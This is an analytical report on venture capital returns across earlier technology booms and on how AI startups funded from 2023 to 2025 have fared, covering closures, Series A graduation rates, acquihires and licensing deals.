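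The weakness of this evidence is the score, which divides the size of a startup's next funding round by the size of its current one and ignores valuations and exits. When Tallybird, the invented bookkeeping startup, raises $4 million and then $16 million, it scores 4, although the value of its seed investors' stake has grown only 2.4x. If it instead raised no more money after its seed round and sold for $1 billion two years later, it would score zero.

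Each score also covers only the step from one funding round to the next, while a 50x return often takes several steps. An investor who owned the best startup of the decade could therefore get an ordinary score, and a hundred exceptional investors could easily go unnoticed among 8,249. Knicker and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that individual managers lack skill.

Still, the results also count against the access explanation. An investor with better access should be able to get into more startups that are about to raise much larger rounds, which should have produced more high scores than random picking did.

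*Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* (2019) reported a similar test that used real returns and had a different result. It examined how well institutions chose among private equity funds raised between 1991 and 2011. The institutions' results varied more than chance would produce, and an institution one standard deviation more skilled than average earned an extra one to two percentage points a year. These institutions were choosing funds, though, which is a different task from choosing startups.

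### How both can be true

An investor can have a valuable advantage and still depend mostly on luck in any one fund. If better judgment or access raised each startup's chance of returning 50x from 1 in 30 to 1 in 20, the average return on a 30-company fund would rise from 2.4x to about 3.3x. That 50% increase in the odds is close to the proportional advantage Jackson and Strebulaev found for investors with at least five earlier successes. But 21% of the better investor's funds would still have no 50x winner, compared with 36% of an average investor's. The gap would be hard to attribute to luck only after 16 funds, when the better investor could expect 24 such winners and the average investor 16.

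The evidence is consistent with lasting but modest differences between investors. Access to deals probably explains part of these differences, while the evidence for superior judgment is weaker. The industry's average return is therefore too optimistic a starting point for an investor who can't get into sought-after rounds, because it includes companies that this investor could not have invested in.

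The profit data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The 12,151 investors put in around $750 billion, and the bottom 95% of them earned about $120 billion in net profit. If that group supplied half of the money, it made about 1.3x before fees. The $100 million fund described at the start needed 1.25x on its investments for its limited partners to break even. This comparison exaggerates the handicap of lacking special access, because it excludes the investors who turned out to be most successful, and some of them may have started without such access.

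Limited partners face the same problem, since successful venture firms often limit the size of their funds and rely on existing investors. New firms have no existing investors to favor. Harris and colleagues found that first-time venture funds raised since 2001 had an average PME of 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds from firms whose previous fund ranked in the top quarter when they were raising the new one. The difference could be chance, and some of the new firms' founders may have brought contacts and track records from established firms. First-time funds were also risky, with 31% finishing in the bottom quarter for their vintage.

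## What happened to startups and their investors in earlier technology booms?

The base rates in earlier sections mix busy years with quiet ones. The AI startups of 2023 to 2025 raised money during a boom in one technology, so startups from earlier booms look like a closer reference class. But results differed greatly between booms, and between years of the same boom. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2020) reports that American venture funds earned 36.2% a year over the 25 years to June 2020, a period that includes the late 1990s, but only 5.1% a year over the last 20 of those years.

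Both figures are internal rates of return, yearly rates that account for when investors paid money in and got it back. Very large early profits raise such a rate, so nobody could have compounded their savings at 36% for 25 years.

### Half of the dot-coms survived

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) found that 48% of 788 internet companies survived through 2004, meaning that the company or a buyer still offered the original service. All 788 had launched a website with something to sell, and the sample came from business plans that companies had sent to one venture fund in the northeastern United States between 1998 and 2002. According to a summary of the research on CIO Index, most people guess that about 90% of the internet startups of the 1990s failed, far more than the study found.

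Within five years, 47% of the dot-coms had closed, close to the 49% for all American establishments born in 2013. From 2000 on, an average of 14% of the dot-coms closed each year, which was similar to the rate in most of the other new industries the researchers examined. The yearly rate was 15% for car makers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s, but about 6% for penicillin makers. Among tire makers, 10% closed each year until 1921, when 30% did.

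Only 14% of these dot-coms ever received venture capital, and 59% raised no private funding at all. VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business* misreported their 48% survival rate as the rate for companies that had received venture capital. The 48% also leaves out 205 internet companies that wrote a plan but never launched. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 38%.

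Goldfarb and colleagues think investors backed too few startups and gave each one too much money. Many venture firms believed in a strategy called "Get Big Fast", which meant spending heavily to win customers before rivals could. Each firm could see what other firms were backing, but not the evidence behind their decisions. Once several had made large bets, the rest gave those bets more weight than their own judgment. The number of internet startups raising venture money rose from about 50 a quarter in mid-1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000. When the large bets failed, investors mostly stopped investing instead of switching to smaller ones. By mid-2002, the number of startups raising money each quarter was back to its 1998 level.

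strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes an online grocer, FreshDirect, that did the opposite. It refined its business from one site in Queens, New York, and put off expanding to other cities.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue against the strategy by noting that companies with more funding were no more likely to survive. But survival is a poor test of a strategy that aims for a few very large winners, because heavy spending could make both closure and great success more likely. Many of the survivors were also small, and a small website costs little to keep running. Three quarters of the companies had raised $1.2 million or less.

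### The year mattered more than the technology

Far more companies survived than produced large gains for investors. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by Hendershott, who examined more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms. A dollar invested in them between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, but almost all the gain came from a handful of companies backed between 1995 and 1997.

Venture funds show the same divide. The table gives Cambridge Associates' figures for their multiples after fees, as of June 2020. The last column shows what investors would have earned by moving the same amounts in and out of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index on the same dates.

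| Vintage | Number of funds | All funds combined | Median fund | Same money in the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 35 | 6.07x | 2.68x | 1.82x |
| 1996 | 39 | 5.07x | 2.26x | 1.63x |
| 1997 | 69 | 3.14x | 1.42x | 1.34x |
| 1998 | 79 | 1.50x | 0.98x | 1.00x |
| 1999 | 103 | 0.95x | 0.81x | 1.02x |
| 2000 | 151 | 1.05x | 0.91x | 1.65x |

A fund that began in 1996 could buy stakes for two or three years and sell them near the market's peak in March 2000. A fund that began in 1999 bought near the peak and had to sell after the crash. More than half of the funds in the table began in 1999 or 2000, so a typical fund of the internet boom started in one of the boom's worst years for starting a fund.

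The crash years still produced very successful companies. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins invested in Google in 1999. But Fortune's *Most venture capital funds lose money* (2011) reported that the typical fund of the previous decade had lost money for its limited partners despite hits such as Google and YouTube.

Paper gains predicted final results poorly. The value of American venture funds rose 240% in the year to June 2000, then fell 29%, 38% and 21% in the next three years. For comparison, *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) reports that funds of the 2023 vintage gained 50.5% in 2025, and these funds have paid out little cash so far.

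### Cloud software and smartphones

The next software boom followed the launch of the iPhone in 2007 and Apple's app store in 2008, while companies began renting computing power over the internet instead of buying their own servers. Here are the vintages from those years, again as of June 2020.

| Vintage | All funds combined | Cash paid back (DPI) | Median fund | Same money in the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
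| 2007 | 2.34x | 1.65x | 1.77x | 2.36x |
| 2008 | 1.85x | 1.24x | 1.44x | 2.55x |
| 2009 | 1.96x | 1.23x | 1.82x | 2.53x |
| 2010 | 3.40x | 2.04x | 2.30x | 2.31x |
| 2011 | 2.78x | 1.13x | 2.01x | 2.28x |
| 2012 | 2.29x | 0.85x | 1.72x | 2.16x |

These results vary much less than those of the internet boom. No vintage lost money, and the lowest median was 1.44x. But the Nasdaq also did very well, and the median fund did not beat it in any of the six vintage years. Funds from the later vintages still held much of their value in unsold investments in 2020, so their final multiples will differ.

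Few people expected the good years. Fortune wrote in early 2011 that many institutions had mostly abandoned venture capital. The 2010 vintage of funds, which had just begun investing, became the best since 1996.

Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan also found in *Private equity performance* that venture funds beat public stock markets in the 1990s and trailed them in the 2000s. Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) reports that venture funds earned 9.0% a year over the 25 years to March 2026, a period that began in the middle of the dot-com crash. The same money invested in the Nasdaq would have earned 12.1% a year.

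It takes many years to find out how good a vintage was. GlobeNewswire's *Venture Capital Returns Continue to Improve Through Q4 2010* (2011) lists the 1999 vintage at 0.94x and the 2003 vintage at about 1.2x at the end of 2010. The 1999 vintage has barely moved since, but the 2003 vintage reached 1.78x by 2020. Sample and colleagues report that funds from 2007 were still paying out significant cash in 2025.

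### Clean energy: a boom that lost money

In 2007 John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, said green technology was "bigger than the Internet". Oil and gas prices were rising, governments were subsidizing clean power, and several solar companies had gone public at high valuations. Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley cleantech don't mix* reports that venture investors put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 clean-energy startups in 2006, and nearly $1 billion into more than 100 startups in 2008.

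Venture firms spent over $25 billion on clean energy between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it, according to Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*. They calculated that more than 90% of the startups funded after 2007 failed to return even the money that Series A investors had put in. The results depended heavily on what the startups made.

| Type of clean-energy startup | Returned per dollar invested |
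|---|---|
| Software and software-based devices | About $3.50 |
| Financing and installing proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other products and services | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

A single company could change the return for a whole year. Startups funded in 2010 returned 45% a year, mainly because Google bought the thermostat maker Nest for $3.2 billion. Counting Nest as a software company instead would lower the 2010 return to −23%.

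Gaddy and colleagues had to estimate much of this. They assumed that Series A investors owned 12% of each company at exit, and they counted a startup as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding. Their study period also leaves out Tesla, whose Series A investors had made an estimated 26 times their money by the day it went public in 2010. However, separate figures that Cambridge Associates collected from fund managers show a similar pattern. For each of the years 2006 to 2009 and 2011, venture funds lost money overall on the energy companies they first backed that year, but made money overall on the startups they first backed across all industries.

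Falling gas prices, cheap Chinese solar panels and the 2008 financial crisis all hurt these startups. But Gaddy and colleagues think many were unsuitable for venture capital anyway, for four reasons. New materials took longer to perfect than investors were willing to wait. Startups often had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories before they knew whether the technology worked. They sold into commodity markets, where an established product set the price and left little profit. And the energy companies that might have bought them were unwilling to pay much for risky startups. Drug startups also need a lot of time and money, but large pharmaceutical companies often buy them before their products reach the market.

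Global Venturing's *Venture capital troubles in clean energy* (2010) covers a paper in which Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda argued that venture funds might need a radically different model to finance clean energy.

### The human genome

Correlation Ventures found that drug and biotechnology investments made in the years after scientists completed the Human Genome Project in 2003 had some of the lowest returns in the industry's history. Many people had expected the project to create a wave of successful biotechnology companies. It was a scientific breakthrough, but it took decades to lead to better drugs and tests.

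Biotechnology returns were ordinary for their time, though. According to Cambridge Associates, biotechnology companies that venture funds first backed between 2003 and 2008 returned between 7% and 19% a year, before fees. They beat the average for all startups in three of those six years. Investors had expected a boom, but they still did much better than investors in clean energy.

### Why booms fund more failures and bigger successes

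In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared 12,285 American startups that raised a first seed or Series A round in busy and quiet quarters between 1985 and 2004. They tracked outcomes up to the end of 2010, and measured how busy a quarter was by the number of startups that raised a first round in it. Going from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) increased a startup's chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%.

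Companies funded in busy quarters that later went public were worth $54 million more on their first day of trading, roughly 18% of the average value. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. If investors chose worse startups in a boom, we would expect these successes to be less impressive. The results held up when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out the busiest quarters of the internet bubble.

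Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", along with more radical ideas. One reason is that investors worry less about whether a startup can raise its next round. The previous sections described a project with a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, which was a good investment if a test cost up to $89. That calculation assumed that a successful test would always lead to more funding. If a quiet market creates a 40% chance that nobody will provide the next $110 even after a good result, the test is worth only about $53 (0.1 × 0.6 × $890).

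If the test costs $70, investors should pay for it in a busy market and refuse in a quiet one. About 99% of such projects will fail, so funding more of them raises the overall failure rate, even though each is worth $19 more than it costs on average. A higher failure rate can therefore mean that investors are trying more good ideas with a small chance of success.

Money can also flow to startups because a new technology has created riskier opportunities, not because investors have become more adventurous. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Limited partners often decide how much to give private equity as a whole, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do. But buyout funds invest in established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new startup technologies.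 The effects were larger when the researchers used only the changes in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors take more risks. The test would be misleading if the optimism that helped buyout funds also made venture investors bolder one to two years later.

The same investors changed their behavior between quiet and busy periods, so an influx of inexperienced investors does not explain the whole pattern. But only experienced investors clearly had bigger successes in busy periods, while inexperienced ones had more failures with little to offset them.

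Investors do not necessarily earn more in a boom. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, note that booms also affect the terms on which startups raise money. If companies that go public are worth 18% more but investors paid 20% more for their shares, the investors earn less even on their successes. Judging by the 1999 and 2000 vintages, high prices can outweigh the benefit of better experiments.

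### Does a new technology bring five good years?

In March 2026, Correlation Ventures used its records of American venture investments to ask whether AI would raise returns. It compared the multiple on all software investments made each year with the multiple in a typical year. Returns rose for about five years after the start of the internet boom, which the firm dates to 1993, and again for about five years after the arrival of smartphones and cloud computing. Drug and biotechnology investments also did well for about five years after CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, appeared in the 2010s.

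Correlation thinks these technologies succeeded because they quickly led to better products for users, which the human genome project did not. It expects AI to follow the successful pattern because people adopted it so fast. It says ChatGPT reached over 110 million downloads in two months, while Instagram took more than two years to get that many and Facebook more than four. If the five good years began with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, they would last until late 2027 and include all the startups funded from 2023 to 2025.

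Correlation cautions that profitable technology shifts are easy to identify afterward. It is also an investor looking for deals, so it benefits if founders and other investors are optimistic about AI. Both successful AI exits it mentions, MosaicML and Neon, were in its own portfolio.

Hindsight affects the starting dates too. If the internet boom began when the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995, the next five years include 1999 and 2000, when investors did worst. The new technologies may not have caused all of the later gains. In the Cambridge Associates data, software startups first backed between 2008 and 2010 did clearly better than startups in general, but so did those first backed in 2002, 2004 and 2006, before the iPhone. Returns on software startups first backed from 2011 to 2013 were close to the average or below it, so part of the rise probably came from a strong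 market for startups of every kind. Biotechnology returns started to rise with companies first funded in 2009, three years before scientists developed CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

Correlation's comparison leaves out clean energy, which is also a problem for its explanation. Solar panels sold in huge numbers, but low-cost Chinese manufacturers won much of the business. Fast adoption shows that customers want a technology, but the startups selling it may still not make a profit.

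### How much of this applies to AI?

Adding clean energy to Correlation's four cases gives five technology shifts, three of which (60%) were followed by high returns. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes that the five are independent and typical of all new technologies, and they are not a random sample.

The results by year are also hard to apply, because nobody knows how far along the AI boom was when investors backed a given startup. By Correlation's dating, 2025 was the boom's third year, which would correspond to 1996. Judging by prices, the boom seems to have been further along. Cambridge Associates' *Private Equity/Venture Capital* (2026) reports that the median valuation reached a record in 2025 at every stage before Series D, and that AI companies received more than half of all the money invested.

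AI startups that build software on other companies' models can often test an idea cheaply, much like the cloud startups and the profitable software companies within clean energy. Startups that train large models are more like the solar manufacturers, because they must pay for a lot of computing before they know whether customers will prefer the result. They could also end up competing mainly on price if rival models are just as good. Unlike solar startups, they can reach customers within months, and large companies are eager to invest in them. Cambridge Associates attributes nearly 70% of the money invested in American startups in 2025 to corporate investors, with much of it going to AI companies in later rounds.

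Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's findings apply best to young AI startups, because they tracked companies from a first seed or Series A round. When an investor buys into a large AI company at a late stage, most of the early uncertainty is gone and the price already reflects much of the company's success, so the investment is no longer a cheap test.

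## How have the AI startups of 2023 to 2025 fared so far?

Most of these startups are still private and operating, so nobody yet knows what their investors will earn. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends Preview* (2025) counts about 17,350 venture deals with AI companies worldwide between the start of 2023 and September 2025, but only 1,507 exits, including some by companies that first raised money long before ChatGPT. Some startups raised several rounds, so there were fewer companies than deals, but exits are still rare.

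### Closures

The most detailed figures on closures come from SimpleClosure, a company that startups pay to handle their shutdown. AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier (*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report*, 2026). The AI companies that closed had a median age of 2.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for the other companies.

These closures are not a random sample, because a startup appears in the data only if it hires SimpleClosure. The figures leave out startups whose founders use a law firm or walk away, and those that find a buyer before shutting down. Subscription software for businesses, known as B2B SaaS, rose from 7.7% of closures in SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) to 27.3% in the first half of 2026. Such a large jump suggests that SimpleClosure also changed how it sorts companies, which could have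 affected AI's share.

SimpleClosure's 2026 report is inconsistent about whether AI closures fell. SimpleClosure writes that it saw "the fewest AI company closures in our company history", but also that a drop in AI shutdowns is not why AI's share of closures is shrinking. The first statement probably refers to the share, which fell from 17.7% to 14.4% over two years. SimpleClosure's total number of closures grew substantially over those years, and if it grew by more than 23%, the number of AI closures rose.

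SimpleClosure compares AI's 14.4% share of closures with its 86% share of the money invested in American startups in the same six months. A few AI companies took most of the money, so this comparison makes AI companies look remarkably safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised almost a sixth of the total in a single round, but it counts as only one company. It would be fairer to compare AI's share of closures with its share of startups of the same age.

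SimpleClosure's figures allow a rough version of that comparison. About four fifths of the AI companies that closed were founded in 2023 or later, and these young AI companies made up 11.5% of all closures. Fewer than half of the SaaS companies that closed were that young, so young SaaS companies made up less than 13.7% of all closures. AI therefore accounts for at least 46% of closures among the young companies in these two groups.

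For comparison, *Do You Have to Build AI to Raise VC Money Today* (Walker, 2026) found that AI startups raised 63% of the small early rounds in business software, based on data from Carta, the ownership-software company. The evidence doesn't show a clear difference between how often young AI companies and other young software companies shut down. On these numbers, the AI companies might shut down slightly less often, but the 46% is a minimum, and the two sources may not cover the same founding years or use the same definition of AI.

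The AI label is unreliable. *State of the Markets* (2026), from the startup lender Silicon Valley Bank, reports that two in five "AI" companies advertise AI capabilities but lack true AI technology.

### Why early closure counts are low

Closures would look rare now even if most AI startups were eventually going to fail. Suppose a new industry produced 100 startups three years ago, 200 two years ago and 400 one year ago, and 10% of the surviving companies close each year.

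| Started | Startups | Closed so far | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| Two years ago | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| One year ago | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 700 | 105 | 15% |

So far, 15% of the AI startups of 2023 to 2025 have closed. This figure is low because more than half of them are only a year old and have had little time to fail. If 10% of the surviving startups close each year, 65% of each year's group will close within ten years (1 − 0.9^10).

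The share of startups that have closed will also rise even if the risk stays the same. If nobody starts another company, it will reach about 24% a year from now. That increase of more than half could be mistaken for a rise in risk, even though each remaining startup would still have had the same 10% chance of closing that year.

Companies that close in a young industry also look short-lived. Of the 595 startups still open in the example, about 60 will close in the coming year, at a median age of 1.8 years. In an older industry that has produced 100 startups a year for ten years and has the same 10% closure rate, the companies that close in the coming year will have a median age of about 4.7 years. The ages differ only because the young industry has few old companies that could close.

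The same effect could explain why SimpleClosure's AI clients were younger than its other clients when they closed. An AI company that started in 2023 or later could be at most three and a half years old by June 2026, which is less than the median age of the other companies that closed.

The early count is even less informative for real startups than in the example. In Carta's figures, only 10% of startups close within two years of their seed round, because most are still spending their investors' money. SimpleClosure expects the AI startups now spending their first funding to succeed or fail over the next two to three years.

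### Which AI startups close?

SimpleClosure's 2025 report describes the AI companies that had closed by then. Most sold applications or "wrappers", products that put a convenient interface on another company's model. Early customers liked these products but could easily switch to a rival. The model developers often added the same features to their own products, and changes in their prices reduced the startups' margins.

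Companies selling tools and infrastructure for AI developers accounted for fewer of the closures than AI applications did, but those that closed had raised about twice as much. The median AI company that closed had raised $2.4 million, slightly less than the $2.8 million for all closures. AI companies made up roughly 12% to 20% of closures at most stages from pre-seed to Series B, so the closures weren't limited to small, early projects. But SimpleClosure doesn't say how many application and infrastructure companies existed. Wrappers were quick to build, so they may dominate the closures partly because there were so many of them.

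Some founders close their startups while they still have money. In the first half of 2026, 91% of the AI companies that closed through SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, had cash left, although the median balance was only $30,000. Among all SimpleClosure clients that gave a reason, 28.1% cited a lack of money and 27.6% said the founders had changed their priorities, fallen out or burned out. By contrast, CB Insights' *Runaway runway* (2026) reports that 70% of startups that shut down since 2023 cited running out of capital. Many founders who hire a company to close a startup properly still have enough money to pay for it, which may explain some of the difference.

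PitchBook's *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) reports that 16.1% of consumer AI companies failed at the seed stage, and that these failed companies had received 34.8% of the seed money. The data include companies that raised money before 2023. In the earlier example of ten startups, the failures received a smaller share of the money than their share of the companies, because they stopped raising money early.

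Here, a few failures had unusually large seed rounds. The median failed company had raised $3.9 million and the median successful one $3.7 million, but the averages were $11.7 million and $4.2 million. The averages account for the whole gap:

share of seed money in failures = (16.1% × 11.7) ÷ (16.1% × 11.7 + 83.9% × 4.2) = 34.8%

A seed investor's losses therefore depended heavily on whether the fund had joined those few oversized rounds. At Series B, the 2.9% of companies that failed had received 5.4% of the money. These rates also understate eventual failures, because some of the companies that PitchBook counts as successful will fail later.

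### Are startups reaching the next round?

The graduation rate, the share of startups that raise their next round, fell sharply after 2021 and has partly recovered. Groups of startups can be compared fairly only if each has had the same amount of time to raise that round.

| Time since seed round | Group | Raised a Series A |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2022 and 2023 | 4–5% |
| | Second quarter of 2024 | 9% |
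| | Third quarter of 2024 | 12.9% |
| | First quarter of 2025 | 10–11% |
| Two years | First quarter of 2021 | About 33% |
| | Recent groups | 14–17% |
| Three years | 2022 | About 25% |
| Four years | First quarter of 2019 | 49.1% |

Most of the table comes from Carta figures in two 2025 pieces by Walker, *Raising Series A Is Still Immensely Difficult in 2025* and *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*, and in an interview with him on Product Market Fit Show, *Q1 2026 w/Carta*. The four-year rate is from a summary of Carta's data by SaaStr, a website for software founders. The recent two-year rate is from Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data*, which summarizes a talk with Walker.

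Startups that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2024 had the best first year of any group since the third quarter of 2021. They were about three times as likely to raise a Series A within a year as those that raised seed money in 2022 and 2023. But startups that raised seed money in the first years of the AI boom have done much worse than those that raised it in 2021, even after two years.

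Comparing startups of different ages exaggerates the decline in the share that advance past the seed stage. *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (Walker, 2025) compares that 24% with 51% for startups that raised seed money in 2020, but by November 2025 the 2020 group had had two more years to raise a Series A. SimpleClosure reports that only 24% of startups with seed rounds of at least $1 million in 2023 had moved past that stage, compared with a historical rate of 55% or higher through 2020. The 2023 group had had at most three and a half years to do so.

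Figures from different providers differ too much to combine. According to VC Brief's *Deep Dive in 2025 AI VC Investment Landscape*, Silicon Valley Bank found that fewer than 9% of 2022 seed companies reached a Series A within three years, while Carta's figure is about 25%. Both providers found that the 2022 group did badly. For comparison, the bank's rate for 2020 seed companies was 22%.

These graduation rates cover startups of every kind, but Carta has separate figures for how long AI companies that raised another round took to do so. *Planning to Raise VC Every 18 Months Is Planning to Fail* (Walker, 2025) reports that among American software companies that raised a Series A in 2025, the median time since their seed round was 2.2 years overall and 1.9 years for AI companies. Among those that raised a Series B that year, the median time since their Series A was 2.7 years overall and 2.2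 years for AI companies.

AI startups seem to raise their next round faster, but the figures may overstate their lead because they include only startups that have already raised it. An AI startup that raised seed money in mid-2023 and a Series A in mid-2025 is counted as taking two years, while its slower competitors are not in the data yet. A category with many young companies will therefore tend to show short waits between rounds, just as its closed companies look short-lived.

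The median wait from seed to Series A for all American startups on Carta had fallen to 1.9 years by the last quarter of 2025 (Walker, 2026, *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*). Walker thinks investors now prefer to fund new AI companies over businesses that raised their seed rounds four years ago.

Startups also need more revenue to raise a Series A than they used to. In the interview, Walker agreed with the host that the median company raising one now has about $3.5 million in annual recurring revenue, up from an older benchmark of $1 million. SVB reports that companies founded in 2022 reached median revenue of $5.6 million after four years, compared with $2 million to $3 million for earlier companies. That is good evidence of demand, although the median presumably excludes companies that closed before their fourth year.

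In 2025, the median AI company at Series A spent $5 of its cash for each $1 of new revenue, more than companies in other sectors, according to SVB's *State of the Markets* (2025). Walker described AI infrastructure startups that raise hundreds of millions of dollars before they have any revenue or a product to sell, and he expects many of them to "flop". Investors can still lose money on a company after a new round raises its price.

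### The software companies that came before ChatGPT

Many of the startups in trouble sell ordinary business software, not AI. They raised money at very high valuations in 2020 and 2021, and now compete with AI products for customers and investors. PitchBook estimates that startups that last raised money in 2021 are worth 68% less on average, and those that last raised in 2022 are worth 52% less, according to The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed*. PitchBook also counts over 220 former unicorns that are now worth less than $1 billion. Business software companies are the largest group, with 75, including the scheduling service Calendly.

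The Next Web attributes the decline mainly to AI. Customers can now build some simple applications themselves by describing what they want, and investors would rather back AI companies growing 200% a year than software companies growing 40%. But AI can't explain the whole decline, because the fallen unicorns also include the cosmetics brand Glossier and the dog-food company The Farmer's Dog. And although AI threatens both groups, companies that last raised money in 2021 have lost more value than those that last raised in 2022, probably because prices in 2021 were too high.

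AI startups are also closing in large numbers, but SimpleClosure handled almost twice as many closures of B2B SaaS companies as of AI companies in the first half of 2026. Its founder, Dori Yona, said that it can be easier for a SaaS company to shut down and start again than to raise money without an AI product. Startups do not seem to be closing sooner, though. The median time from a startup's last funding round to its closure was 2.28 years in the first half of both 2025 and 2026.

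Others survive but haven't given their investors an exit. In Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026), the investor Isabelle Freidheim says most of the startups struggling to find a buyer are profitable but grow too slowly. Thousands of startups that predate ChatGPT are still looking for an exit, and many still carry their valuations from 2020 or 2021. If one of them sells for 68% less than its last valuation, the investors who bought in at that valuation depend on their liquidation preference to recover their money. Earlier investors may still make a profit.

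A count of failed AI companies misses part of AI's effect on startup failure, because it leaves out older companies that AI caused to fail. If a venture fund from 2021 owns both kinds of company, its gains on AI companies may partly offset the losses AI caused in its other holdings.

### Bought for their people

A struggling AI startup often has a team that a buyer wants because it knows how to build AI products. PitchBook counted 181 acquihires of AI and machine-learning startups in 2024 and 322 in 2025, SimpleClosure reports. SimpleClosure's 2025 report covered hundreds of closures, 15.9% of them AI companies, which would be fewer than 160 AI closures even if the total were nearly a thousand. A closure rate can therefore miss a large share of the startups whose business didn't work.

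How much investors receive depends on how the buyer divides the payment. Suppose a large technology company wants the engineers at Tallybird, the invented bookkeeping startup that has raised $20 million. It offers $5 million for the company and $10 million in pay for engineers who stay three years. The investors receive the $5 million, or 0.25x what they put in. If the buyer had paid the full $15 million for the company, they would have received 0.75x. A database would record an acquisition in both cases, probably without a price.

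The number of small AI acquisitions has grown, but the total spent on them has not. Law360 reports that acquisitions of AI companies for less than $300 million rose from 759 in 2023 to 991 in 2024 and 1,460 in 2025. Their total value was about $9.5 billion in 2024 and $9.3 billion in 2025, so the average price fell from roughly $9.6 million to $6.4 million. These averages are rough because many small deals have no public price. The venture investor Tunguz counts 1,271 AI acquisitions without a disclosed price in 2025, up from 398 in 2020.

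Acquisitions have increased most among the youngest companies. Walker (2025) reports in *Early Stage Startup Acquisitions Jumped 30 Percent in H1 2025* that acquisitions of early-stage startups on Carta rose by more than 30% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, mainly because of acquihires. In the first half of 2026, buyers acquired 421 startups of all kinds on Carta, the most for any first half of a year. Investors would need to know the sale prices to judge whether that record is good news.

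### Hiring the leaders and licensing the technology

Large technology companies have also taken over AI startups' teams without buying the startups. The large company hires the founders and many of the researchers, and pays the startup for a license to its technology. The startup can pass that money to its shareholders and continue with the remaining staff. Such a deal is quicker than a merger and less likely to need approval from competition regulators beforehand.

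Tunguz gives the payments for Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The other amounts in the table and the accounts of who was paid come from press reports at the time. The companies did not publish full details.

| Startup | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Who was paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650M | Investors got about 1.1x to 1.5x |
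| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330M | Investors got roughly their money back |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.5B | Investors got about 2.5 times the price of the last round, and the founders and staff were also paid for their shares |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4B | About half went to investors and half to the roughly 40 people Google hired |

Microsoft's payment was less than half of the roughly $1.5 billion that Inflection had raised. If Inflection's investors did get back more than they put in, some of the money must have come from funds the company had not spent. Their return was still far below the tenfold return that venture investors usually want. Adept, which was developing software to operate other programs, had a similar result.

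Character.AI's investors did better. They had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023 and more than doubled their money in about 18 months. Noam Shazeer, its co-founder and largest individual shareholder, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars and returned to Google.

The split caused anger at Windsurf, which made a coding tool. The chief executive and about 40 colleagues left for Google, while more than 200 employees stayed behind, many expecting little or nothing for their shares. A few days later Cognition, a rival AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf and said every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. Walker said on A Product Market Fit Show that such deals have made it harder to recruit a startup's first engineers, who now worry that a buyer will leave them out.

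All four startups stayed open after the deals, at least at first, so a count of closures at the time would have missed them. Counting them as ordinary successes would be just as misleading, because they lost the people investors had backed. Investors can classify these deals only by the multiple they returned, which ranged from about 1x to several times the money invested.

According to Tunguz, Meta paid $14.8 billion in June 2025 for 49% of the data-labeling company Scale AI, valuing the whole company at about $30 billion. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. Scale was founded in 2016, so its early investors had waited much longer for a return than Character.AI's had.

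### Three well-known failures

Builder.ai, Humane and Jasper often appear in lists of failed AI startups, but only one of them failed in the sense of going bankrupt.

Builder.ai, a London company, promised to make building an app easy by having AI software and human programmers do the work. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025, after an internal review, it cut its estimate of its 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender then seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company entered insolvency proceedings in May. Creditors are paid before shareholders, so its investors probably lost all or nearly all of their money.

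Humane made the AI Pin, a $699 device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. It sold poorly and got harsh reviews. In February 2025, HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's software and patents, and hired many of its staff. The pins stopped working later that month. Humane had raised over $230 million, so its investors as a group got back at most about half the money they had put in.

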